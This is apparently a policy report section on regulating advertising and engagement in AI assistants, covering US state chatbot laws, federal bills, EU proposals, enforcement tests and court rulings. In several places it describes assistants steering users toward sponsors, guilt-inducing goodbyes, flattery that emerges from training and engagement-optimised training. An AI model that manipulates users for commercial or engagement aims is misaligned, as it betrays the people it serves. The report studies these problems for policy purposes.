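In August 2026, Senator Markey's office announced that the Senate Commerce Committee had passed the bill unanimously. The bill then needed approval from the full Senate and the House. Its advertising ban would cost OpenAI little, because the company already tries to keep advertisements away from people under 18. But the ban would turn a policy OpenAI can change into a legal duty.

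For adults, the main proposal in Congress is a disclosure rule. Representative Magaziner's AI Advertising Disclosure Act would require a notice when an assistant recommends or favourably mentions a product under a commercial arrangement (Magaziner's office, *Magaziner Introduces Bill*, 2026). The notice would have to appear before or beside the recommendation, in plain language, where the user can see it without scrolling. The bill would also bar companies from instructing their assistants to deny having commercial relationships when a user asks directly.

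The bill would change little about ChatGPT's present advertisements, which are already labelled and separate from the answer. It matters more for advertising that a model works into the answer itself, though it may not cover all of it. Magaziner's office warns that a sponsor can benefit when an assistant leaves out competitors, but the duty the office describes covers only recommendations and favourable mentions. The duty may therefore not apply when a company is paid to leave out a sponsor's rivals and its assistant recommends nobody.

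### Limits on keeping minors talking

Washington and Oregon enacted chatbot laws within about a week of each other in March 2026. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares them with California's earlier law, SB 243.

California relies mainly on notices and safety procedures. At three-hour intervals, a chatbot's operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law does not otherwise limit the techniques operators use to keep them talking.

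Oregon restricts rewards designed to prolong use, such as points for coming back every day. It also forbids a chatbot to "simulate emotional dependence" with minors. Washington's law covers many more practices, including excessive praise, imitating a romantic relationship, discouraging breaks, encouraging isolation from family, and prompting minors to return for emotional support. A companion chatbot that makes a 15-year-old feel guilty for saying goodbye would probably break the Washington law.

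Washington also restricts chatbots from encouraging minors to give gifts or spend money to maintain their relationship with the chatbot. This directly limits income, especially for companion apps that sell extras. The other restrictions limit income indirectly, by reducing the time users spend with a chatbot, which a company can turn into advertising views or subscriptions.

The wording leaves much for courts to interpret. Washington does not define "excessive praise", and a ban on encouraging children to keep secrets from a "trusted adult" could cause problems if that adult is abusing the child. Companies will have to guess where the limits are, and some may apply the strictest version everywhere.

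Individuals can sue under all three laws. California and Oregon let them recover $1,000 per violation without proving they lost that much. Washington relies on its general consumer protection law and sets no fixed sum, which makes suing over small losses less attractive.

Idaho also enacted a chatbot law, S 1297, in 2026, and a Georgia bill was awaiting the governor's decision that spring. California legislators were considering two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would ban targeted advertising to minors in chatbots. By November, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). One of them, Michigan's SB 760, had passed a chamber and would limit engagement optimisation but not advertising.

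In Congress, Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act lists specific features instead of using general terms such as "excessive praise". IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would keep minors away from chatbots with features known to increase addiction or unhealthy attachment. The bill's examples include typing bubbles, avatars, memory of earlier conversations and conversations longer than two hours.

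The list also includes requiring payment to continue a conversation. Many assistants earn money this way, by giving free users a limited number of messages and then offering a subscription. The bill might therefore restrict subscriptions for minors as well as engagement techniques, which none of the other American proposals clearly does.

Companies could owe up to $5,000 for each affected minor. For 200,000 minors, the maximum would be

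200,000 × $5,000 = $1 billion

A list is easier to enforce than a vague standard, but it can also cover harmless features, such as a typing bubble that shows an answer is coming or memory that lets a tutor pick up where the last lesson ended. The bill's four named sponsors are all Democrats, but Republicans have written their own chatbot bills, including Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act and Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act.

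### Which assistants do the state laws cover?

The reach of the three West Coast laws depends on how they define "companion chatbot", as set out in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Washington's definition covers a system that gives human-like answers and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". California's is similar, but the system must also be able to meet a user's social needs. A general assistant that remembers its users could meet both definitions, even if most people use it for homework or recipes.

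Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never raises emotional subjects on its own would probably not be covered.

All three laws exempt tools for customer service and business use. California's exemption applies only if the bot has no other purpose, so the law would still cover an assistant sold to both offices and households.

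Whether the extra duties for minors apply also depends on what the company knows about a user's age. California's apply only if the company actually knows that the user is a minor. Oregon's also apply if it has reason to believe so, for example because the user mentions a school timetable. Washington's apply if the company knows or if it aims the chatbot at minors. A company that avoids finding out its users' ages is therefore less likely to owe these duties in California than in Oregon.

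For adults, these laws require notices and crisis referrals. All three require companies to set up procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm in any user and referring that person to a crisis service. In Washington, a chatbot must also tell every user that it is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. California and Oregon require this notice when a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. None of these duties restricts advertising or engagement techniques aimed at adults.

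### Who is writing the state bills?

Companies that expect a law to pass often do better by narrowing it than by opposing it, as telemarketers did when they won an exemption for calls to recent customers. Some AI companies appear to be doing the same. In an NPR investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write US states' safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

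A few words in a definition can greatly change which products a law covers. One limited to apps that people download for companionship misses general assistants such as ChatGPT. Legislators may have good reasons for a narrow definition, because rules about simulated romance make little sense for a tool that sorts invoices. The exemptions need more attention than the list of forbidden practices, which is the part most people will read.

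Companies have begun lobbying over these bills while advertising still provides only a small share of OpenAI's revenue. But most state bills are about safety and engagement, so the companies may be trying to protect their product designs or avoid lawsuits more than to protect their advertising income.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national rule, or it could bar states from regulating AI and set no rule of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them.

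The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The order called for the proposed federal law to exempt state child-safety rules, and that exemption would protect much of what Washington and Oregon have enacted. It would not protect a state law that restricts the advertising shown to adults.

Court challenges may be a more immediate threat to chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that companies could challenge them under the First Amendment. The California and Washington laws have clauses that keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. Oregon's law has no such clause, so a successful challenge to its engagement limits might endanger more of the law.

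### What European law already covers

The European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and from targeting ads at anyone using sensitive data such as their health or religion. It also bans manipulative interface design on these platforms. The Act defines an online platform as a service that publishes its users' material to the public, as a social network does, so an assistant that answers one person in private does not clearly qualify.

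The AI Act applies to assistants more clearly. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It protects adults as well as children. The threshold is high, so an assistant that steers someone to a slightly worse coffee machine would probably not reach it, but one that talks a vulnerable person into a ruinous investment might.

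Two proposals from autumn 2026 would go further. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September. Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it.

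Roeingh points out that a child can become dependent on a chatbot without any single message being harmful. The chatbot might remember that the child was lonely, say it missed them and promise always to be there, and the dependency might appear only after months. A provider would have to predict this before launch, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and flattering even if nobody designed it that way, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the article covers a system's behaviour as well as its design, so a provider could hardly defend itself by blaming the training.

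The KIDS Act might affect adults indirectly. A company that cannot tell adults from minors would have to give everyone the version designed for children, or start checking ages.

### The Digital Fairness Act and adult users

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Companies that broke it could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

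Article 17 covers addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies would have to let people switch these features off. Two days before publication, Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported that a leaked draft also contained specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

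This is an opt-out rule, so it would probably leave most of the practice in place. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch the features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted an opt-in rule.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing cookies so tiresome that people blamed the law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points to some protection against this in Article 29 of the proposal, which forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new duties. A company that hid the switch behind several menus might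 therefore break the law.

The Commission's reasoning about business models fits social media better than AI assistants. Social media companies already depend on endless scrolling and autoplay for their advertising income, whereas most assistants still earn little from advertising. By covering both in one article, the Commission would give assistants a lenient rule that it wrote partly to avoid disrupting social media companies.

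Consumer law has traditionally concerned decisions to buy something. Article 3 of the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service also counts as a commercial decision, so a company could break the law by manipulating people into staying with its AI assistant, even if they never spent any money.

Article 12 would extend two of the Digital Services Act's limits on advertising beyond online platforms. A company could not target advertisements by profiling someone it knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or by using sensitive personal data about anyone. It would not have to collect extra data to find out people's ages. An assistant could probably still match an advertisement to an adult's current question if it did not build a profile or use sensitive data.

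In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it. An advertiser might still reach someone who has just told an assistant about money troubles, unless another rule on unfair practices applies.

Lobbying over the Digital Fairness Act began well before the law appeared. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, says that large technology companies and their associations tried to weaken or stop it. TikTok argued in the consultation that there was very little need for new rules, according to the European Parliament's page tracking the law's progress, *Digital Fairness Act*.

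Companies got part of what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much lobbying contributed. In early 2025 Commission officials were already discussing an off switch as well as the stricter default. The proposal included the off switch, the milder option, and companies can now press Parliament and the member states to weaken it further.

China has considered limits that would also cover adults. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The draft would forbid providers from making dependence a design goal and require them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

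## Which restrictions on AI assistants do the precedents support?

The precedents most strongly support a ban on payments that change an assistant's answer. None of the main assistants openly sells places in its answers, so the ban would remove little existing income. Disclosure has also worked badly where people get a single recommendation they have to take on trust. A ban on advertising to minors has good precedents too. The case for banning all advertising is weaker, and a limit on engagement optimisation would need a definition that lawmakers have not yet found.

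| Rule | Closest precedent | Likely circumvention | Evidence an enforcer would need | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all advertising | The BBC's ban | Using conversations to target advertisements on other services | Test accounts; company accounts | Less free use |
| Ban on payments that change an answer | Bans on adviser commissions and payment for order flow | Fees under other names; favouring the company's own products | Contracts, payment records, model instructions | Fees for shopping agents |
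| Ban on advertising to minors | Quebec's and Sweden's bans | Not finding out users' ages; chatbots based on toys | Test accounts that behave like a child's | Age checks for adults |
| Ban on targeting from conversations | Germany's opt-in rule for sales calls | Storing conclusions about users instead of their words | A log of the data behind each advertisement | Less relevant advertisements, and perhaps more of them |
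| Limit on engagement optimisation | Britain's "natural breaks" rule for television | New features that do the same job | Training records and trial results | Loss of useful features, such as memory |

### A ban on all advertising

The BBC has kept advertising off its licence-funded services for a century. But Britain began with a single broadcaster and a licence fee to pay for it. Many companies compete to provide AI assistants, and no government has offered to replace their advertising income.

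A complete ban would also remove the kind of advertising with the weakest evidence of harm. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. About 27% of this group chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than on the search page and far fewer than when the model argued for the sponsored books. A labelled advertising box below an answer is more like the neutral list than like a chatbot arguing for a product.

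A cap on the amount of advertising has a better precedent in the limit Britain set on television advertising in the 1950s, which has lasted. A cap for assistants should count advertisements per day, because a limit per answer would reward a company for prolonging conversations.

### A ban on payments that change an answer

Adviser commissions and payment for order flow (PFOF) gave the advisers and brokers whom clients relied on a reason to favour whoever paid them. The comparison with AI assistants fails in two ways. A company can bias millions of answers with one instruction, while human advisers advise clients one at a time. Financial regulators also license the firms they inspect, whereas nobody licenses AI assistants.

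The rule could be short: a company that provides an assistant may not accept a payment that could influence which products the assistant recommends, ranks or buys. Most of the difficulty is in defining "payment", which has to cover at least four things:

- **Commissions and fees.** These include a share of each sale, a referral fee, a charge for being considered at all, and "marketing support" that rises with sales.
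- **Equity stakes.** A seller might give the company shares instead of cash. Banning every shareholding would be impractical, since a large company may own a sliver of thousands of others through investment funds. The rule could set a threshold, perhaps 5%, and also cover any smaller stake that a seller grants as part of a commercial deal.
- **Data deals.** A retailer might supply its sales records cheaply in return for better treatment. Markey (2026), in letters to AI companies, raised the possibility that a seller could pay a developer to train a model more heavily on its material.
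- **The company's own products.** No outside money changes hands, but the company earns more if the user buys from it.

The last item needs a different remedy, because a company cannot give up income from its own products. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes forbidding companies to steer users towards their own products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. That rule suits a general assistant better than a shop's own chatbot, which most people expect to sell the shop's goods. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that customers who used Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Keen shoppers may be more likely to use Sparky, but with a gap like that, a retailer would not want its assistant to suggest buying less.

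The definition can be tested on three cases.

A coffee-machine maker pays $4 a click for a labelled advertisement below ChatGPT's answer. The rule allows this if the payment buys only the space. OpenAI would have to keep the model from seeing who had bought advertisements, and could not train the model, or choose between versions of it, based on how much advertising revenue its answers bring in.

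**A commission on a purchase made by an agent.** A user tells an assistant to buy a particular coffee machine. One shop sells it for $180 and pays a 4% commission, and another sells it for $170 and pays nothing. If the assistant chooses the first shop, its provider earns $7.20 and the user pays $10 more. The rule forbids the commission. Requiring the same 4% from every shop would not solve the problem, because the provider would still earn more when the user paid more, and nothing if the assistant advised against buying.

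The provider could charge the user instead, as the June 2026 draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* expressly allows. A flat fee per purchase would discourage small purchases, much as advice fees discouraged people with small savings from getting advice. Covering the fee in a monthly subscription would avoid this for people who already subscribe.

Suppose a café owner asks for the best suppliers of coffee beans, and the first supplier on the list has paid to be there. A ban on paid placement in answers would forbid this even if the assistant labelled the entry "Sponsored", because the order of the list is part of the answer. The supplier could still buy an ad in a box below the answer. A disclosure rule would allow the paid ranking. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55% still chose a sponsored book after the model's sales pitch.

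The third case is the least clear, since merely listing sponsored books first had little effect in the same experiment. But people choosing a book looked through several. If an agent ordered from whichever supplier was listed first, the ranking would determine which supplier got the sale.

### How would anyone prove a breach?

An investigator would begin with contracts and payment records. The purpose of a payment should matter more than its name, as in BaFin's test for PFOF. If a seller has paid for a recommendation, the investigator does not have to show that the user got a worse product. Warner's draft sets a harder test because it forbids an agent to benefit itself "to the detriment of the user". Enforcing that would require establishing what a better purchase would have been.

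Where the purpose of a payment is in dispute, an experiment can help. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the change in the probability of a recommendation:

influence = P(recommendation with the intervention) − P(recommendation without it)

Suppose an investigator puts the same 1,000 questions to two versions of an assistant. The version with the sponsor's instructions recommends the sponsor 450 times, and the version without them does so 300 times. The instructions raise the rate by 15 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce. An outsider cannot run this test, because only the company has the version without the instructions. The law would have to give the regulator access to it.

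If the bias comes from training, a version without it may not exist. Regulators might then fall back on general tests of whether an assistant acts in its user's interests, such as those Greenwood (2026) proposes in *Loyal Agent Evals*. Poor results would justify an investigation, but they would not prove that anyone had paid for the bias.

Private lawsuits would not be enough because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, users cannot see this kind of steering and usually lose too little to sue. They also argue that disclosure fails when an agent acts without showing the alternatives. They would only require companies to disclose referral fees and revenue-sharing deals, but their argument better supports banning these payments.

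Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that one short instruction from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all 12 models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But users have to suspect a bias before they try to remove it. The ban would not stop sellers who pay the provider nothing from writing their web pages to appeal to AI models.

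### A ban on advertising to minors

In one respect, this rule would be easier to apply to assistants than to television. The FTC could not keep commercials from small children in 1978 without also removing them from programmes that older people watched. An assistant answers one person at a time, so a company can withhold advertisements from a 12-year-old and still show them to the child's parents.

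To comply with a ban on advertising to minors, a company has to know which users are minors. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, suggests that phones and computers should let parents mark a child's account once, and then pass that signal to apps and websites. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes such a ban, but the signal would make one much easier to enforce. The signal would miss children whose parents never set it.

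The ban should include product placement within answers, as the *SAFE KIDS Act* would, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Curtis (2026). It also needs to deal with chatbots that are themselves advertisements. American rules on children's television allowed half-hour cartoons about a line of toys, and a toy company could now offer a chatbot that talks as one of its characters and never mentions a price.

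### A ban on targeting from conversations

Germany requires consent before a sales call because the call intrudes on people at home. Targeting is harder to notice than a call, because a user who sees an advertisement for a loan cannot tell whether it came from today's question or from last month's conversation about debt.

OpenAI's ban on advertisements near sensitive subjects extends to "emotionally reliant contexts", according to NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, an advertising industry paper. Markey asked whether the company might still use such a conversation to choose an advertisement to show later. A rule about where advertisements appear would not prevent that.

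Ambrose replies that critics misunderstand targeting, because companies usually sell advertisers access to a type of person rather than the person's data. That answers the fear that advertisers will read the conversation, but not the concern that the assistant's provider will use a bad moment in someone's life to sell them something.

An intermediate rule seems better than a complete ban. It would let companies match an advertisement to the current question, require consent before they use earlier conversations, and forbid any use of sensitive ones. It would also have to cover what companies infer from conversations, since a company could delete a conversation and keep the note "worried about money". *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) recommends a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, even temporary ones. The research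 had support from Apple, Snapchat and TikTok, among others, so the recommendation is not just a campaigners' demand.

### Why is engagement harder to define than payment?

A payment from one party to another leaves a record, but engagement is only a result, and both good answers and manipulation produce it. A pupil may return to a tutoring assistant every day because it teaches well, or because it makes them feel guilty for missing a day.

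Britain's "natural breaks" rule raised a similar problem, because somebody had to judge which breaks were natural. But anyone watching a televised play could notice a contrived pause, whereas users can't see how a company trained its model.

One approach is to ban named features, such as rewards for daily use or goodbyes that make people feel guilty. An inspector can check for these from the outside, but companies can invent substitutes. The list may also include features that people value, as the Addictive Design Act's does. Busch and colleagues give the example of read receipts, which some regulators consider addictive and many people find useful.

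A list also works badly for behaviour that nobody designed, such as sycophancy, which *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes may emerge from training. Ambrose objects that "sycophancy" is too vague a word for a law, since users may disagree about whether "please" and "thank you" are polite or fawning.

The other approach is to ban the training objective, so that a company may not train a model to keep people talking. This would cover tricks that no legislator had thought of. But "the objective" may not be in one place. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger:

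1. Paid annotators compared two answers and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained a model to predict their choices and used its scores as the main reward.
2. Other models predicted what real users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used some of these predictions to select training examples.
3. Meta tested new versions on users for seven days at a time. The best raised one measure of engagement by 19.4%.

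A law that only forbade rewarding a model for longer conversations might leave all three steps legal, because the annotators judged single answers, the predictions helped select examples, and the trials compared finished models. A company could even remove engagement from training and still release whichever version kept people talking longest.

A broader ban could stop useful work. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training a well-being assistant on several kinds of user behaviour, weighting signs of therapeutic progress alongside signs of a continuing relationship. The paper acknowledges that the same method could be used purely to increase engagement. A regulator could distinguish the two uses only from internal records showing what else the company measures and how much weight it gives each measure.

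For now, a short list of banned features has better support, starting with manipulative goodbyes. Lawmakers could also require companies to keep records of their training signals and trials, and later use those records to write a sound rule about objectives. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in a policy brief on the Digital Fairness Act, would go further and make companies prove that their designs do not exploit users. That burden seems reasonable for companion chatbots, whose purpose is an emotional relationship, but excessive for a tool that converts recipes.

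Simple time limits look less promising. Busch and colleagues cite a Chinese survey in which 77% of minors got around limits on video games by using other people's identities.

### The case for acting now

Barcay argues in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster* (2025) that if companies reward models for generating advertising revenue, the models will learn forms of influence that no engineer designed. Barcay runs the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, and wants rules that go beyond disclosure before this revenue model becomes established. This argument supports restricting what companies train models to do more than it supports banning labelled ads below the answer.

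The investor Mark Cuban called for a ban on all advertising in AI models in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Mark Cuban wants to ban AI ads* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show. He later moved towards accepting clearly labelled advertisements beside the answer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues compare assistants with early smartphones, which gave apps broad access to personal data. Apple and Google tightened the rules only after several years, a series of scandals and action by the FTC. Owens and Law also anticipate the objection that AI is too complex for a duty of loyalty. They reply that if a company cannot make its agent act for the user, that is a reason not to release the agent.

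### The case for waiting, or for doing less

Ambrose's main objection is that advertising pays for free services, so restrictions would hurt poorer households most. The talk show's hosts made the same point about Cuban's proposal, warning that the best tutoring tools would end up behind paywalls. This is a serious argument against banning all advertising, but a much weaker one against banning only paid places in answers, because no major free assistant appears to depend on selling them.

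A complete ban on advertising in assistants could also weaken competition. Google and Meta could fund their assistants with advertising elsewhere, while a new company would have only subscriptions and investors' money. Germany's ban on payment for order flow (PFOF) similarly favoured large brokers that could afford to replace the income. But *Advertising in AI Models* (2026), a journal commentary, argues that hidden advertising itself threatens free markets, because sellers would compete to influence the assistant instead of competing to offer better products.

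Ambrose also warns that lawmakers are acting before researchers know much about how chatbots affect children, and that differing state laws could become a costly patchwork. The newness of the evidence is a good reason for caution about restricting engagement. It is a weaker reason for caution about paid recommendations, which governments have dealt with in finance and broadcasting for decades. Ambrose supports compulsory labels for sponsored content, so the disagreement is about whether labels are enough.

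The FTC has also leaned towards disclosure. Under a policy it proposed in 2026, a company could avoid a charge of deception by stating clearly and repeatedly that its system puts other aims ahead of what users expect, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Biasing the answers would remain legal as long as the company kept disclosing it.

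### What would American courts allow?

A complete ban on advertising in assistants would probably be the hardest restriction to defend under the commercial speech test. The advertisements are mostly lawful and truthful, and a court could point to labels or a cap as milder measures. Radio companies lost their challenge to the cigarette advertising ban in 1971, but that was before the Supreme Court gave advertising its present protection.

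A ban on paid recommendations is easier to defend under the Constitution than limits on targeting. A hidden paid recommendation misleads people, and the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. To ban labelled paid recommendations, the government would need evidence that labels do not work, which experiments have begun to provide. Limits on targeting could fail under *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing but allowed other uses of the same data.

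Courts have disagreed about limits on engagement, in cases that concern social media:

- In December 2025 a judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that could cause addiction, eating disorders or drug purchases. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* quotes the judge's finding that it imposed "content-based restrictions on speech".
- In February 2026 another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors, as DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) reports.
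- In August 2026 a third judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

All three rulings were preliminary, but they suggest that a law is more likely to survive in court if it restricts a method, such as personalising a feed, than if it restricts anything that might lead to a harm the law lists. A chatbot's features are harder to separate from speech than a feed is, because features such as manipulative goodbyes consist of words.

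### Replacement income, transition and review

A payment ban needs little replacement income, since assistants could still earn money from subscriptions, business customers, users' fees and labelled advertisements. A complete advertising ban would need more. A government could, for example, give people on low incomes a voucher for the assistant of their choice. At the $8 a month that OpenAI charges for its cheapest American plan, vouchers for ten million people would cost

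10 million × $8 × 12 = $960 million a year

OpenAI is likely to earn roughly that much from advertising worldwide in 2026. Letting people choose the provider would also reduce the risk of political pressure on a single state-funded service, like the pressure the BBC faced in 1926.

The transition to a payment ban could be short. Warner's draft gives the FTC one year to write detailed rules, and a similar period would let companies rewrite their contracts. The ban should then apply to existing contracts as well as new ones, to avoid repeating Australia's mistake of exempting advisers' old commissions.

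When lawmakers review a restriction should depend on how much they know about its subject. A payment ban could stay in force unless the legislature repeals it, with a public review after about three years. Limits on engagement features should have an expiry date, because some of those features may prove harmless. A cap on advertising could be reviewed when advertising reaches 10% of the covered companies' revenue from assistants, before the companies depend on it too heavily for a stricter limit to be practical.
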